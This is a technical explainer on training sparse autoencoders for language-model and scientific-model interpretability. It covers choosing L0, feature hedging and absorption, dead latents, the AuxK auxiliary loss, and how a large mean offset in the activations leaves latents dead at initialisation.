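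$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(v_i, v_j)\right|$$

If the true features are perpendicular, any two latents in a correct dictionary have a cosine similarity of zero. If two latents are each tilted by 10 degrees towards the same third feature, their cosine similarity is sin²(10°), or about 0.03.

Earlier versions used a different measure, the decoder projection score. This score is the Nth largest dot product between inputs and all the dictionary directions, where N is far larger than the number of active latents. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents, values of N near 16,000 worked best. A clean direction should have a dot product near zero with most inputs, because its feature is absent from them. If a direction mixes several features, it also responds to the others it contains, which spreads out the dot products and raises the Nth largest.

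To use either score, a researcher trains autoencoders at many values of L0, computes the score for each, and looks for the minimum. On the data with 50 features, the pairwise score was lowest at an L0 of 11. On language models the curve can be nearly flat above the best L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also look for the elbow, the point just before the score jumps as L0 falls.

A sweep takes a lot of compute because every point on it is a full training run. An alternative is to adjust L0 during a single run to minimise the score, starting high to avoid damaging the dictionary. This worked well on artificial data, but on language models it needed a lot of tuning, partly because the score takes many steps to respond to a change in L0 and is very flat near the best value.

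### Results on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran the sweep on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each, with three random starts per L0. They compared the pairwise score with sparse probing, which tests how well a simple classifier can recognise a property of the text from a few latents. The probes mostly used 16 latents, and the benchmark has over 100 tasks.

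On Llama, the pairwise score had a clear minimum, much as it did on artificial data. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but changed little over a wide range of higher values, and its minimum fell somewhere in that range. The elbow was at an L0 near 200 in both models, and sparse probing also peaked there.

They also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The pairwise score was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At higher L0, JumpReLU's latents were less similar to each other and its probing results were clearly better. The earlier projection score had given about the same L0 for both designs, so the estimate depends somewhat on the choice of score.

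The agreement between the elbow and the probing peak is the best evidence that L0 matters in real models, because the score uses no labels and the probes don't use the similarity between directions. It is stronger evidence against a very low L0 than for any particular value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same point and recommend the score mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values. They expect it to be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled probing tasks may not exist.

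### L0 in released autoencoders

An L0 of 200 is higher than most people use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the reported L0 of public autoencoders listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in SAELens, a software library, and found that most were below 100.

Gemma Scope 2, a large release published in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), has similar values. It covers all layers of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its sparse autoencoders use JumpReLU (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). The model card for one of the 4-billion-parameter models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, gives three target ranges.

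| Autoencoders | L0 |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, "small" | 10–20 |
| Gemma Scope 2, "medium" | 30–60 |
| Gemma Scope 2, "large" | 60–150 |
| HierarchicalTopK comparisons on Gemma-2 2B (2025) | 32–128 |
| SAEBench (2025) | 20–1,000 |
| Estimate from the Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b sweeps | about 200 |

Even the "large" setting is below 200, and the "small" one is at most 20. SAEBench extends well past 200 because it was meant to compare designs over a wide range. The table doesn't prove that the Gemma Scope 2 values are wrong, since nobody has shown that an estimate from two small models applies to Gemma 3. Explanation scores are also better at low L0, which is a reason to choose it. But if the sweeps are right, some of the latents that score well are mixtures whose strongest activations happen to look clean.

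### Weak points in the argument

The artificial features are perpendicular, but a language model's features probably aren't. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the strong correlations in text lead to dictionaries with highly similar directions. If the model's own features overlap, the dictionary with the lowest pairwise score may not be the most accurate. High similarity in a trained dictionary could also come from either overlap in the model or mixing in the autoencoder, and the score can't distinguish between them.

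Even random directions in 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Gemma-2-2b's activations, have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.018, so mixing is detectable only if it raises the score noticeably above that level. It must also affect many latents, because the score averages over all pairs, about 537 million for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. If a tenth of the latents share a component, only 1% of the pairs become more similar.

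*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, resembles a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. Many features are more specific versions of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". The true L0 is 34. The researchers trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45 and measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature.

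No L0 gave a correct dictionary. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.97. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, so choosing L0 meant trading one for the other. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction in most designs while slightly lowering F1, as hedging would predict.

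The researchers settled on an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most designs, below the true value of 34. A likely reason is that the dictionary has only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so some features in each input have no latent. If so, the best L0 depends on the dictionary's width as well as the data. Released dictionaries range from about 16,000 latents to a million, so a model may have no single best L0.

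Probing results also vary more than the peak near 200 suggests. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well single latents detect the first letter of a token in Gemma-2-2B in *A is for Absorption*. The cleanest latents came from autoencoders with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. They warn against reading an optimal L0 from these averages because the results varied by letter. Still, the L0 that probes best in the same model can differ considerably depending on the property and the number of latents in the probe.

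Probing results are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the measures in SAEBench and found that two of them, which test whether editing latents removes a chosen concept, shouldn't be used at their standard settings. The remaining measures varied more between repeated evaluations of the same autoencoder, and were worse at telling autoencoders apart, than researchers had assumed. With that much noise, a sweep can still show broad trends but may not show exactly where a peak is.

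Different latents may also need different settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined the full distribution of dot products between inputs and dictionary directions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The distribution was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000, which suggests mixing. It was narrow at 200 and even narrower around zero at 750, but at 750 a second group of large values had appeared. They suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU can handle this better because it has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it performs better on probing tasks at high L0.

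Plain TopK has an additional difficulty that none of these experiments tested. BatchTopK can give more latents to inputs with more features, so in the artificial data it is enough for k to match the true average number of features per input. TopK gives every input the same number of latents. In the dataset with five features, about 32% of inputs would contain more than two features even if the features were independent, and TopK at k = 2 would have to drop something from each of them. The theorem therefore still applies when k equals the true average. Raising k to the largest number of features in any input would avoid this, but here that means k = 5, which lets all five latents be active at once and so imposes no sparsity. If the number of features varies a lot between tokens, no single k is strictly correct for TopK, and the best value is a compromise between inputs.

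Most of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers, and Chanin is an author of every paper on hedging, absorption and L0 discussed here. The sweeps cover a few layers of two small models. A derivation, a controlled experiment and two measures on real models support the finding that a very low L0 does harm, but there is much less evidence for the specific value of 200.

### Feature absorption

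Latents can also fail through feature absorption, which no choice of k is known to prevent. In feature absorption, a specific latent represents a general feature on some tokens, and the general latent stays inactive there. Chanin and colleagues found an example in a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder with an L0 of 59. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its dictionary direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When they removed the component, zeroing the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

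Absorption occurs when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose the general feature is present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, all of which also contain the general one. If each feature has its own latent, the average L0 is 0.30. If the specific latent instead represents both features and the general latent stays inactive on those inputs, the average drops to 0.25 and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues obtained this solution when they trained a sparse autoencoder on four artificial features that included one such pair.

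Under TopK, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, which lowers the reconstruction error whenever the input has more than k features. A larger k weakens this incentive, but a solution with absorption may still reconstruct the input as well as one without it, so training need not remove the absorption. The errors of the two solutions are exactly equal only when the sizes of the two features involved keep a constant ratio.

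The main differences from hedging, as Chanin and colleagues set them out, concern the cause and the effect of width:

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction loss with too few latents, or too few active ones | Pressure to use fewer active latents |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | One implies the other |
| Encoder and decoder | Both gain the same component | They change in different ways |
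| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a set of TopK autoencoders on Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more frequent at low L0 and in wide dictionaries, but changing either setting did not remove it. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates.

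Absorption, rather than hedging, could explain some of the jump in the pairwise score below an L0 of 200 and some of the fall in probing results. If two specific latents each absorb an equal amount of the same general feature, their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, far more than mild hedging produces. Absorption also lowers recall, which hurts probing.

The one direct measurement of hedging at different L0 values found that L0 had a small effect. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old dictionary directions moved along the new ones. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should lose the part that a new latent now covers. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a very low L0 increased this movement for BatchTopK, but much less than a narrow dictionary did. The test is designed to detect too few latents in the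 dictionary, so it may miss mixing caused only by too few active latents.

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. In Matryoshka autoencoders, nested training reduces absorption, but the narrow inner dictionaries increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by changing the weight of each nested part in the loss, though both problems remained.

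## Dead latents and the auxiliary loss that revives them

Widening a dictionary helps only if the added latents are used. In wide autoencoders, many latents can stop firing early in training and never start again. Simon and colleagues point out that if 70% of a dictionary's 32,000 latents are dead, it can represent at most 9,600 features. The surviving latents may then each have to combine several features.

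Dead latents also waste compute. TopK ranks every pre-activation, so the encoder has to calculate the dead latents' values too, and Gao and colleagues found that calculating pre-activations takes up much of the training compute. Dead latents make reconstruction worse as well. By Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 scaling law, a dictionary at k = 32 with 90% of its latents dead can do no better than one a tenth as wide, which makes the part of the error that shrinks with width about 45% larger.

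The main loss can't revive a dead latent, because TopK gives unselected latents no gradient. The latent can become active again only if something else changes, for example if the pre-activations of competing latents fall.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

Anthropic researchers developed two earlier remedies for dead latents in L1 autoencoders. Resampling, from 2023, periodically gives dead latents new weights. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a TopK version that draws one random input per dead latent, computes its reconstruction error, and scales that error to length one. The result becomes the latent's dictionary direction, and the same vector scaled by 0.1 becomes its encoder row. Ghost gradients, which Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton described in *Circuits Updates* (2024), instead add a loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error.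 The method replaces their ReLU with an exponential, which has a positive slope everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. It often left no dead latents but roughly doubled the compute. A month later, Anthropic reported that ghost gradients brought a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones.

### How AuxK works

AuxK, the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced, also trains dead latents on the error, but with less compute. The training code counts the tokens since each latent last fired and flags the latent as dead when the count reaches a threshold, typically 10 million. With batches of 131,072 tokens, that is about 76 training steps.

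For each input, the autoencoder first computes its normal reconstruction x̂ from the k selected latents. It then returns to the pre-activations u, ignores every latent that isn't flagged, and keeps the k_aux largest of the rest. Writing D for the set of dead latents, the remaining steps are

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

$$a = \text{TopK}_{k_{\text{aux}}}(u \text{ restricted to } D)$$

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

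$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The usual settings are k_aux = 512 and α = 1/32. Gao and colleagues chose k_aux as a power of two close to half the width of the activations, and they found training isn't very sensitive to either setting. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because it reuses the pre-activations the encoder has already calculated.

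To see how the auxiliary loss changes a dead latent, suppose the error on some input is e = (0.6, 0.8), and the only dead latent has direction v = (1, 0) and pre-activation 0.2. Then ê = (0.2, 0), and the auxiliary loss is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. Gradient descent moves v along e − ê = (0.4, 0.8), which turns it towards the error. Because v has a positive dot product with e − ê, the same step adds a positive multiple of the shifted input to the latent's encoder row, so the latent will respond more strongly to similar inputs.

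AuxK leaves the top-k selection unchanged and trains a dead latent until its pre-activation is among the k largest on some token. The latent then no longer counts as dead and learns from the main loss.

The gradient of the auxiliary loss could also reach the live latents, since e depends on x̂. The implementation in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* prevents this by treating e as a constant. It also divides the loss by the variance of e, so the training signal doesn't weaken as the error shrinks. Gao and colleagues normalise their auxiliary loss for the same reason, but separately for each token.

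If a latent is inactive only because its feature is very rare, the flagging rule still marks it as dead, and AuxK trains it on errors unrelated to that feature. Gao and colleagues therefore describe one activation per 10 million tokens as "in some sense the minimum density", though the small weight α may let some rarer latents survive.

The ReLU can also limit AuxK. If an implementation applies it to the dead latents too, those with negative pre-activations contribute nothing to ê and get no gradient. This is one reason AuxK fails on activations with a large mean.

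### Starting the encoder from the decoder

The other main remedy is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, up to scale. Gao and colleagues choose random dictionary directions and point each latent's encoder row in its dictionary direction. Anthropic independently adopted the same initialisation in spring 2024.

To see why this helps, let r be the input after subtracting the bias, and suppose that a single latent with unit direction v is active with activation a. The squared error is

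$$\lVert r - a v \rVert_2^2 = \lVert r \rVert_2^2 - 2a\,(v \cdot r) + a^2$$

If the encoder row equals v, then a = v · r, and activating the latent lowers the error by a². If the encoder row is an unrelated random direction, v · r is close to zero on a typical input, so activating the latent raises the error by about a². The gradient then pushes the latent's activation down, and the latent may drop out of the top k before its direction becomes useful.

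After initialisation, the two sets of weights train separately, unlike Makhzani and Frey's tied weights. In Neel Nanda's replication of Anthropic's 2023 work, published alongside it on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the median cosine similarity between a trained latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. Nanda argues that the two directions serve different purposes, since the encoder has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder has to represent the feature itself.

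### Dead latents in GPT-2 and GPT-4 dictionaries

Gao and colleagues tested AuxK and the matched initialisation on a GPT-2 small dictionary with 2 million latents and k = 32. Without either, up to 90% of the latents were dead. With one or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to using both together.

The low k and the large number of latents both make this a hard case. If all latents fired equally often, each would be active on about two tokens in a batch of 131,072, compared with 128 tokens for the dictionary with 32,768 latents at the same k. A latent that starts out slightly weaker than the others is therefore trained on few tokens before it stops firing.

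Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations. At the end of training, 7% of its latents were dead. That is more than a million, but far fewer than the roughly 22 million dead latents in a 34-million-latent autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained the same year. Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to train theirs to convergence. Longer training might have lowered the 7%, since the dead count tended to fall during training in the GPT-2 test.

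A low share of dead latents doesn't show that the live ones are useful. Shi and colleagues note that the 7% figure measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and that matching the live latents to the model's features requires separate tests. Nanda's autoencoder had no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together. Anthropic later suggested that such latents had never learned a useful dictionary direction.

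Latents can also fire at very uneven rates when nearly all of them are alive. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, 99.3% of the latents in a TopK autoencoder fired at least once in a million tokens, yet 75% fired at less than a tenth of the average rate. The paper calls these latents "near-dead", which slightly overstates the problem. With k = 256 and 2,048 latents, a tenth of the average rate is still one token in 80, far more often than a typical latent fires in a wide dictionary. Adding a penalty on squared activations left almost no latents below that rate but lowered explained variance from 90.0% to 84.6%, so more even firing is not an improvement in itself.

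### Whether TopK causes or cures dead latents

Some accounts present dead latents as a side effect of TopK. Bal, for example, describes latents that are no longer selected as TopK's "own failure mode". TopK does add a way for latents to die, because a latent can have positive pre-activations but never rank in the top k on any input, whereas a plain ReLU would keep it active.

Smaller values of k make this competition harder. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports the share of dead latents in autoencoders trained on text embeddings for medical search, from two embedding models, BGE and Gemini:

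| Embeddings | Latents | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 3,072 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini | 9,216 | 29.4% | 14.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini, with AuxK | 9,216 | 0.4% | 2.0% | not reported |

On the Gemini embeddings, the share of dead latents fell sevenfold as k rose from 64 to 256. AuxK removed most of the dead latents at both values of k for which the paper reports its effect. The difference between 0.4% and 2.0% is within the uncertainty, so it doesn't show that AuxK works better at smaller k.

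An L1 penalty can kill latents too. Whenever a latent fires, the penalty pushes its activation down, and if the latent's dictionary direction doesn't yet help the reconstruction, the reconstruction loss doesn't counteract that push. Anthropic described the penalty killing latents before they learn a useful direction as "a constant struggle" in training. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoder, which had 22 million dead latents, used an L1 penalty rather than TopK.

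There is good evidence that TopK is not a cure for dead latents, although the evidence above and the many inactive ReLU latents in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* might suggest that it is. Gao and colleagues' ReLU baselines had about as few dead latents as their TopK autoencoders, or fewer. On GPT-2, they used resampling four times while training the baselines. On GPT-4, they replaced it with a gradual increase in the L1 penalty over the first 5% of training.

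By April 2024, Anthropic's L1 autoencoders had less than 1% dead latents without resampling or an added loss, such as ghost gradients, to revive them. Anthropic had also trained dictionaries with several million latents without problems. Its recipe combined the matched initialisation, a penalty that rose from zero over the first 5% of training, and a learning rate that fell to zero over the last 20%. The team hadn't tested every choice separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

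The best case for TopK as a cure for dead latents comes from outside language models. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained autoencoders on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model. They had more difficulty controlling "dead" features in preliminary experiments with an L1 penalty than after switching to TopK with AuxK. However, they call features "dead" when a small set of latents fires on every example and the rest of the dictionary goes largely unused, which is partly a problem of dense latents. They also introduced TopK and AuxK at the same time, and they give no figures for the L1 runs. This is weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues' baselines, which came from a search over penalties and learning rates.

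Their TopK runs are more informative about k. These runs used 2,048 to 16,384 latents, k from 16 to 256, and a dead-latent window of 5 million mesh-point activations, about a month of weather. With a smaller k, dead latents took much longer to revive, especially in wide dictionaries, and some autoencoders never reached 90% alive. At the extreme of k = 16 and 16,384 latents, each batch has only eight top-k places per latent, compared with 128 at k = 256, so a revived latent faces much more competition for each place.

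MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that other settings for AuxK might help, since they used each activation only once and couldn't train for longer. Their formula for the auxiliary reconstruction adds the bias b_pre, which Gao and colleagues leave out. If MacMillan and Ouellette's code also adds it, some of the dead latents' training goes toward cancelling the bias, which could slow their recovery.

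TopK alone therefore neither causes nor prevents dead latents. A small k in a wide dictionary makes them likely, but initialisation and training methods can prevent most of them with either TopK or an L1 penalty.

### Learning rates and newer remedies

Lowering the learning rate also seems to reduce the number of dead latents. Gao and colleagues noticed this with an autoencoder that had been training at a high rate, but they describe the observation as anecdotal, and the schedules they tried didn't consistently reduce the number of tokens needed for convergence. A plausible explanation for the effect on dead latents is that large updates can push a latent out of the top k in a few steps, after which it has no gradient to bring it back. Makhzani and Frey instead lowered k gradually, which gives latents more chances to fire early in training.

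Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses a similar idea for JumpReLU autoencoders. It initialises the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input, then raises the sparsity penalty throughout training. A second, very small penalty gives each latent a gradient on every input where it doesn't fire, whereas AuxK acts only after a latent has been silent for millions of tokens. This penalty doesn't depend on the reconstruction error, so it can revive a latent without making it useful. Anthropic found it extremely helpful against dead latents but hadn't tested all of its design choices separately. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), *Gemma Scope*'s JumpReLU autoencoders have no dead-latent loss and rely on matched initialisation and gradual increases in the learning rate and sparsity penalty.

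*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changes how the encoder scores latents, using cosine similarity so that the size of the vectors counts for less. To see the effect on dead latents, the paper turned the auxiliary loss off and trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Qwen3-8B for 50 million tokens. These are the results for the version with a separate setting for each latent:

| Layer of Qwen3-8B | Dead, standard encoder | Dead, cosine scoring |
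|---|---|---|
| 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% |
| 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% |
| 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% |

On Gemma-2-2B, the standard encoder left 54% to 69% of latents dead, and cosine scoring left at most 0.1%. Cosine scoring thus almost eliminates dead latents on this model, though it only reduces their number on the other. With the auxiliary loss, both encoders kept at least 99% of their latents alive and reconstructed about equally well, so cosine scoring adds little to AuxK for preventing dead latents. Cosine scoring still did better on sparse probing, an advantage that dead latents can't explain.

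Other recent work keeps AuxK but adjusts it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) makes the loss weight depend on the number of dead latents and turns the loss off when there are none. No recorded checkpoint had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the loss to a design in which latents from all layers of a model compete for the same active slots. In its version of the loss, the dead latents from all layers compete with one another.

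AuxK is less reliable when few latents are active. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, dead latents increased at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK autoencoders, and even more in Matryoshka ones, although both used the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents still fired occasionally, so the researchers suspected that training had settled on a poor solution. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested parts of the Matryoshka dictionary left fewer dead latents and produced a better autoencoder, especially at low L0.

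## Why some latents are dead before training starts

AuxK and matched initialisation keep most latents alive in language-model autoencoders, but AuxK works far less well on some other networks. Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings, including the auxiliary loss, on GPT-2 and on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, compared with 72% on AlphaFold3. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the settings were the same, the cause had to be in the activations.

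Simon and colleagues found that most of the latents were already dead at initialisation. They had first suspected that unusual activations distort the gradients and gradually break the encoder. They count a latent as dead if it is active on none of 100,000 held-out examples. This test is shorter than the usual 10 million tokens, but the share of dead latents had levelled off by 100,000 examples.

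### The constant part of a pre-activation

In the networks with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activations have large values that barely change from token to token. Write x̄ for the mean activation. If the bias b_pre starts at zero, as it did in these experiments, the pre-activation of latent i is

$$u_i = w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \bar{x} + w_i \cdot (x - \bar{x})$$

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on what the input contains.

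Suppose one dimension of the input is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's encoder row has a weight of 0.01 on that dimension, the dimension adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation on every input. The rest of the pre-activation has a standard deviation of about 1, so the total is positive on practically every input. With a weight of −0.01, the dimension subtracts about 10 and the pre-activation is practically never positive. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that dimension respond to the content of the input.

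A latent can start out dead in two ways. If the constant part of its pre-activation is far below zero, no input raises the pre-activation above zero, so the ReLU always outputs zero. If the constant part is moderately positive, the latent passes the ReLU but always ranks below latents with larger constant parts, so it never reaches the top k.

### Two formulas for the share of dead latents

Simon and colleagues measure the size of the mean relative to the variation with

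$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \bar{x} \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. This γ is unrelated to the coefficient in the GPT-4 scaling law.

Each encoder row starts as a random unit vector. In d dimensions, its dot product with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. The constant parts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖x̄‖/√d across latents, while the varying part of a single latent has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across inputs. The constant parts are γ times as spread out as the varying parts, whatever the value of d.

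Among N inputs, the largest varying part is typically about C standard deviations above zero, where

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

and Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution below a. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. A latent never rises above zero if its constant part is more than C‖σ‖/√d below zero. This is C/γ standard deviations of the constant parts, so the share of such latents is

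$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

To reach the top k, a latent has to clear a higher bar. When γ is large, the constant parts mostly decide the ranking, and nearly the same k latents win on every input. The bar is then the kth largest constant part among the n latents, which is t_k standard deviations above zero, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). The varying part can again make up a gap of C/γ, which gives

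$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With n = 8,192, k = 64 and γ = 8, C/γ is 0.53 and t_k is 2.42. About 30% of latents, Φ(−0.53), never rise above zero, and about 97%, Φ(1.89), never reach the top k. The second figure includes the first, so about 67% of latents pass the ReLU on some input but are always outranked. That leaves about 240 latents to fill the 64 places on each input.

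| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

In the limit, the sign of the constant part determines whether a latent rises above zero, and only the 64 latents best aligned with the mean are ever active. In a longer test with 10 million inputs, C is 5.2, and at γ = 8 the share of latents that never rise above zero falls only to 26%, and the share that never reach the top k only to 96%. A larger k lowers only the second share. At k = 512, 84% of latents never reach the top k, and 30% still never rise above zero.

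### How well the formulas fit

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data, with 100 random feature directions in 50 dimensions and a constant offset in one dimension. A larger offset always left more latents dead at initialisation. Changing the variation while keeping the offset fixed gave the same curves, so the number of dead latents depends on the ratio of offset to variation rather than on either alone. The result also held for dictionaries between 10 and 100 times as wide as the input and for k from 5 to 100.

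Across 454 layers of 19 networks that process text, images, proteins or genomes, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at initialisation was 0.89 for latents that never reach the top k and 0.82 for those that never rise above zero. γ therefore puts layers in roughly the right order, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how accurately it predicts the percentages.

The formula also fits AlphaFold3, whose γ is about 15. It gives 98.4% dead latents at initialisation, and the measured figure was 98%. The fit is worse for ESM3. In the layer that Simon and colleagues used for most tests, γ is about 8 and the formula gives 97%, but they report 83%.

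Such gaps arise partly because real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest varying part among 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations above zero instead of 4.26, so some inputs activate latents that the formula counts as dead. Replacing C with 8 lowers the predictions at γ = 8 to 16% and 92%. Because 92% is still above 83%, extreme values may not explain the whole gap. In layers without extreme values, the formula for latents that never rise above zero was accurate to within 1%.

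The top-k formula is also loose when γ is below about 3, because the latents in the top k then change from input to input. Neither formula accounts for how the variation is distributed over directions, which can kill latents even when the mean is zero.

Tokens with very long activation vectors inflate σ, but multiplying all of a token's pre-activations by the same factor doesn't change which latents rank highest. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token before computing γ. Without this step, the correlation between γ and dead latents across the layers of DINOv3-7B, an image model, was −0.61, opposite in sign to the real relationship.

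### Slow recovery during training

A dead latent gets no gradient from the main loss, so it can recover only if other weights change. Simon and colleagues tracked recovery on artificial data for up to 2 million training steps and found that the two kinds of dead latent recover in different ways.

Latents that are merely outranked recover quickly. At first, the latents aligned with the mean are active on every input, and their activations grow until they reconstruct the mean. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the threshold for entering the top k and lets other latents in. At γ = 20, this took about 200,000 steps. It took equally long with the bias frozen, so this kind of recovery doesn't need the bias.

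Latents that never rise above zero depend on the bias. As b_pre approaches x̄, it cancels their negative constant part. With a frozen bias, none of them recovered. With a trainable one, recovery was slow because the bias itself learned slowly:

| γ | Share of the mean that the bias had learned |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps |
| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
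| 30 or more | 50–70% after 2 million steps |

At a γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead at the end.

The bias learns slowly partly because the gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, which contains the large mean, whereas the gradient for the bias is not. The latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error the bias would have learned from. When Simon and colleagues froze everything except the bias, it learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training it had learned only 87% after a million steps.

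The absolute size of the mean matters too. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, compared with 500 for the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training without a remedy, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. The bias learns a large mean slowly because the Adam optimiser usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. At a rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, the bias would need roughly 4 million steps to learn AlphaFold3's mean, even if that mean were spread evenly over the model's 384 dimensions.

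Gao and colleagues note that the bias's learning rate should in theory be proportional to the magnitude of the data, though they found that a very wide range of rates worked. They rescaled every input to length one, so their bias never had to change much.

### What AuxK can and cannot fix

During this quick recovery, some of the active latents shrink until they fall below zero, where only the bias can revive them. At γ = 20, about one latent died this way for every two that entered the top k. At γ = 30 or more, about as many died as entered, so the total number of dead latents hardly changed. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of outranked latents fell by 79 percentage points while the share stuck below zero rose by 76.

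AuxK mainly prevents these new deaths. It gives latents outside the top k a gradient while the top-k cutoff is falling, which helps keep their pre-activations above zero. It doesn't help latents whose pre-activations are already negative on every input, and it doesn't make the bias learn faster. AuxK is therefore most useful at a γ of about 10 to 20, where many of the persistently dead latents died during training. At higher values of γ, most of them had negative pre-activations from the start.

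AuxK can sometimes work at a high γ, which complicates this explanation. On artificial data with a γ of 40, it eventually left about as few dead latents as subtracting the mean did, but this took about 800,000 steps. In another experiment at the same γ, it left more than 84% of latents dead at all but the highest learning rate.

Ghost gradients also fail to fix the offset. Simon and colleagues suspect that the exponential used in ghost gradients becomes too small to help when the pre-activation is far below zero.

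### Subtracting the mean

If the offset causes the deaths, removing it should prevent them. Setting b_pre to x̄ before training makes the constant part of every pre-activation zero and adds no computation at run time. Simon and colleagues found 83% of latents dead at initialisation on ESM3 without this step and almost none with it. On AlphaFold3, centring reduced the share dead at initialisation from 98% to less than 5%. By the end of training on ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead in the uncentred autoencoder, about 25% in the one with AuxK, and almost none in the centred one.

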